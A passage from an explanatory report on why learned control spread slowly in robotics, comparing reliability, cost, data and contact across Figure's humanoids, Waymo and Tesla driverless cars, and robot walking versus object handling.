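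The gap between 9% and 56% probably overstates the benefit over normal practice, because the weaker network started from random weights, whereas most VLAs, including Helix 02, start from a network already trained on images and text. But with half as much data for adapting to the tasks, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in unfamiliar homes as its predecessor, Helix 02, had at a single site where Figure had collected training data. Salvador (2026) notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Helix 2.5 had practised the three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. A 56% success rate is still too low for everyday chores, and Figure says it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

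The reliability explanation works well where a classical machine already does the job almost perfectly, as with a repeated weld, but it is weaker for jobs like handling mixed parcels or crumpled towels. Classical control had no such record in those jobs, so a learned system needed only to be cheaper or more convenient than a person. Reliability delayed the adoption of learning there only until systems were about 99% reliable, and they did not have to match the precision of a welding arm.

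### Cost

Factories replace machines slowly. The IFR assumes that each robot works for 12 years when it calculates how many are in operation. On that assumption, an arm bought in 2018, the year before ETH Zurich published its learned walking controller, would last until about 2030.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of a robot installation at two to three times the price of the arm, because the buyer also pays for grippers, guards, conveyors, programming and testing. A factory that changes the controller has to stop production and test the installation again. On a line that completes a car every minute, an hour's stoppage means 60 fewer cars, so a slightly better controller may never make up for the lost production.

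Training on real machines is also expensive, while simulated trials cost only the computing. Suppose a real trial takes 30 seconds and a person needs another 30 seconds to put the objects back. A million trials would take one robot 1.9 years of nonstop work, and paying the person $30 an hour throughout would cost $500,000. If one trial in a thousand broke a $1,000 part, repairs would add another million dollars.

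Closing the data gap by paying operators $30 an hour for 100,000 years of teleoperated data would cost about $26 billion in wages alone. Lichtenberg puts this year's investment in humanoids at nearly $12 billion. A rich industry could afford the wages if it believed the data would work. Recordings of people cost less because they need no robot.

Hardware has become cheaper as well. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a reply to the Atlanta debate, argues that cheap equipment for collecting data changed robotics more than any new training method did. It compares the Franka arm, at about $30,000, with a kit of four simpler arms on a mobile base for slightly more. The cheap arms are less precise but can do a wider range of things. With another invention, a hand-held gripper, people can record useful movements without a robot.

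Whether a robot pays for itself depends heavily on how many hours it works. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's previous humanoid placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, according to Salvador. Rivière and Denain list the company's current humanoid at $130,000. If a robot at that price lasted five years and worked 1,500 hours a year, about the rate in the pilot, it would cost $17 an hour before power, repairs and supervision. Working 20 hours a day would bring that below $4.

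Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person to handle an object, but they can work while people sleep. A household robot that takes half an hour over the laundry still saves its owner time.

Cost explains the slow turnover of factory robots and part of the data shortage. It doesn't explain much about controllers for robots that customers already own and can update with software, as Spot's owners did.

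### Driverless cars

A driverless car has to react quickly, and a mistake can kill someone. At 50 kilometres an hour, each extra tenth of a second before the brakes respond adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. If deadlines or safety rules were the main obstacle to machine learning, we would expect driverless cars to have adopted it later than robots that fold towels.

Driverless cars adopted machine learning earlier. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and its cars had driven well over 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

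Waymo's researchers compared crashes involving the company's driverless cars over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. US crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so even a fleet that never had a fatal crash would have to drive 250 million miles before researchers could conclude, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

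Data and contact can both explain why cars came first. Anyone who drives a car produces a record of what they saw and how they moved the wheel and pedals, and Goldberg finds that robots lack this pairing of images and actions. Driving is also a narrower task, because a car has to steer and control its speed without touching anything except the road.

Reliability explains why cars still took so long. Google began its driverless project in 2009, eleven years before the public service opened. Waymo's cars could handle ordinary traffic long before that, and most of the remaining work concerned rare events, some of which still cause trouble. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. Waymo also recalled its software that month because cars had driven past stopped school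 buses.

Goldberg has heard that Waymo combines learning with conventional engineering, which matches the company's own descriptions. A large learned model interprets the sensor data and proposes a path. It also lists the objects and road features it has found, so that other software can check the path before the car follows it.

Tesla relies more on learning. In 2024 it released driver-assistance software in which a single neural network for city streets replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. Tesla also has access to far more driving. If five million of its cars each drove for an hour a day, they would produce 570 years of driving every day, although the company keeps only a small part of it. Even so, when Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car to supervise it, and the company began removing these employees only in January 2026.

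Tesla's experience suggests that a lack of data isn't the whole explanation. The company had more driving data than any robot company could hope for and a neural network fast enough to drive a car, but it still took longer than Waymo to let cars drive without supervision. Tesla's reliance on cameras alone may be part of the reason, since Waymo also uses laser scanners and radar.

Cars are an imperfect test because they differ from robots in funding as well as data. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, more than Lichtenberg's total for humanoid makers for the year. But cars do show that a field can use large neural networks in a machine with tight deadlines and strict safety requirements once it has enough data, a task without difficult contact, and time to deal with rare failures.

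### Walking and handling objects

Comparing walking with handling objects gives a similar test within robotics. A robot losing its balance has to respond within a few tenths of a second, while one picking up a cup can usually wait. If timing explains the slow adoption, robots should have learned to handle objects before they learned to walk.

| | Walking | Handling household objects |
|---|---|---|
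| Time available to decide | tens to hundreds of milliseconds | often a second or more, if nothing else moves |
| Main source of practice | simulation | recordings of people and robots |
| Contact | feet on the ground | many surfaces, some of them soft or slippery |
| Usual tolerance for position errors | centimetres | millimetres or less |
| After a failure | the robot usually gets up | someone may have to pick up or replace the object |
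| Learned control in paid service | by 2024, perhaps several years earlier | mostly trials, apart from simple jobs such as folding towels |

If real-time deadlines explained the slow adoption, machine learning should have reached handling before walking, which has the tighter deadline. It did for choosing a grip. A Cornell network chose grips in 2013, six years before ETH Zurich's quadruped walked with a learned controller. But that network only chose the grip from an image and left the movement to conventional software. Learned control of the whole movement reached customers later in handling than in walking.

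The humanoid with Helix 02 shows the same contrast within one machine. Figure could train its 1 kHz balance network entirely in simulation. The hands follow slower networks, which have five times as long for each command, but no simulator could supply the training data they needed, so Figure built the app that takes in 1,800 hours of video every hour.

The effects of data and contact are harder to separate from each other than from the effect of timing. Simulators reproduce feet on the ground well but fingers on objects badly, so walking robots had plenty of simulated practice and household robots had little. GEN-1's results suggest that contact holds learning back mainly by limiting this practice. GEN-1 learned from recordings of real hands touching real objects, so no simulator had to predict the friction, and it then folded cardboard boxes with a 99% success rate.
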